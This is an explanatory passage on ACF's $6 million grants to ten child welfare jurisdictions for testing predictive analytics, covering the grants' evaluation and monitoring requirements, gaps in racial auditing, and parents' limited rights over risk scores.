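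Ten jurisdictions won grants of roughly $600,000 each, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some projects will help triage hotline calls, and others will help with placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, who heads the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), said all the projects would support workers' decisions rather than make them. He added that any state can already claim a 50% federal match for certain costs, so the tools could spread well beyond the ten.

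Several of these places have experience with risk scores. Counties in Indiana and Oklahoma were in the 121-county study of open-case tools, and Ohio ran a model for ten months. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation's project could be especially informative, because the main US studies compare Black, Hispanic and white children and include almost no findings on Native American children.

The grants could also solve the sample-size problem that has limited every trial so far. Detecting a modest change in removals takes tens of thousands of children, which is more than one county is likely to supply but within reach of a large state. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to evaluate their projects, but the project requirements don't call for random assignment. Agencies must also monitor their models by checking risk thresholds, reviewing the weights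 and allowing for overrides, but the list of monitoring tasks doesn't include comparing results by race or income.

Families' rights are less settled than the funding. In 2022, Stapleton and colleagues wrote that no regulations governed how agencies could use these models. The executive order, like most such orders, gives parents no right they could enforce in court. In Allegheny and Oregon, each agency's own policy determined whether parents could learn their score.

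The grant terms may also make it harder for agencies to produce results by race. As first published, they call for applicants to show experience with "equity considerations" and "bias mitigation". They also forbid, as far as the law permits, spending the money on "DEI- or DEIA-related research", meaning research on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The terms don't specify whether the ban covers an audit of foster care placements by race.
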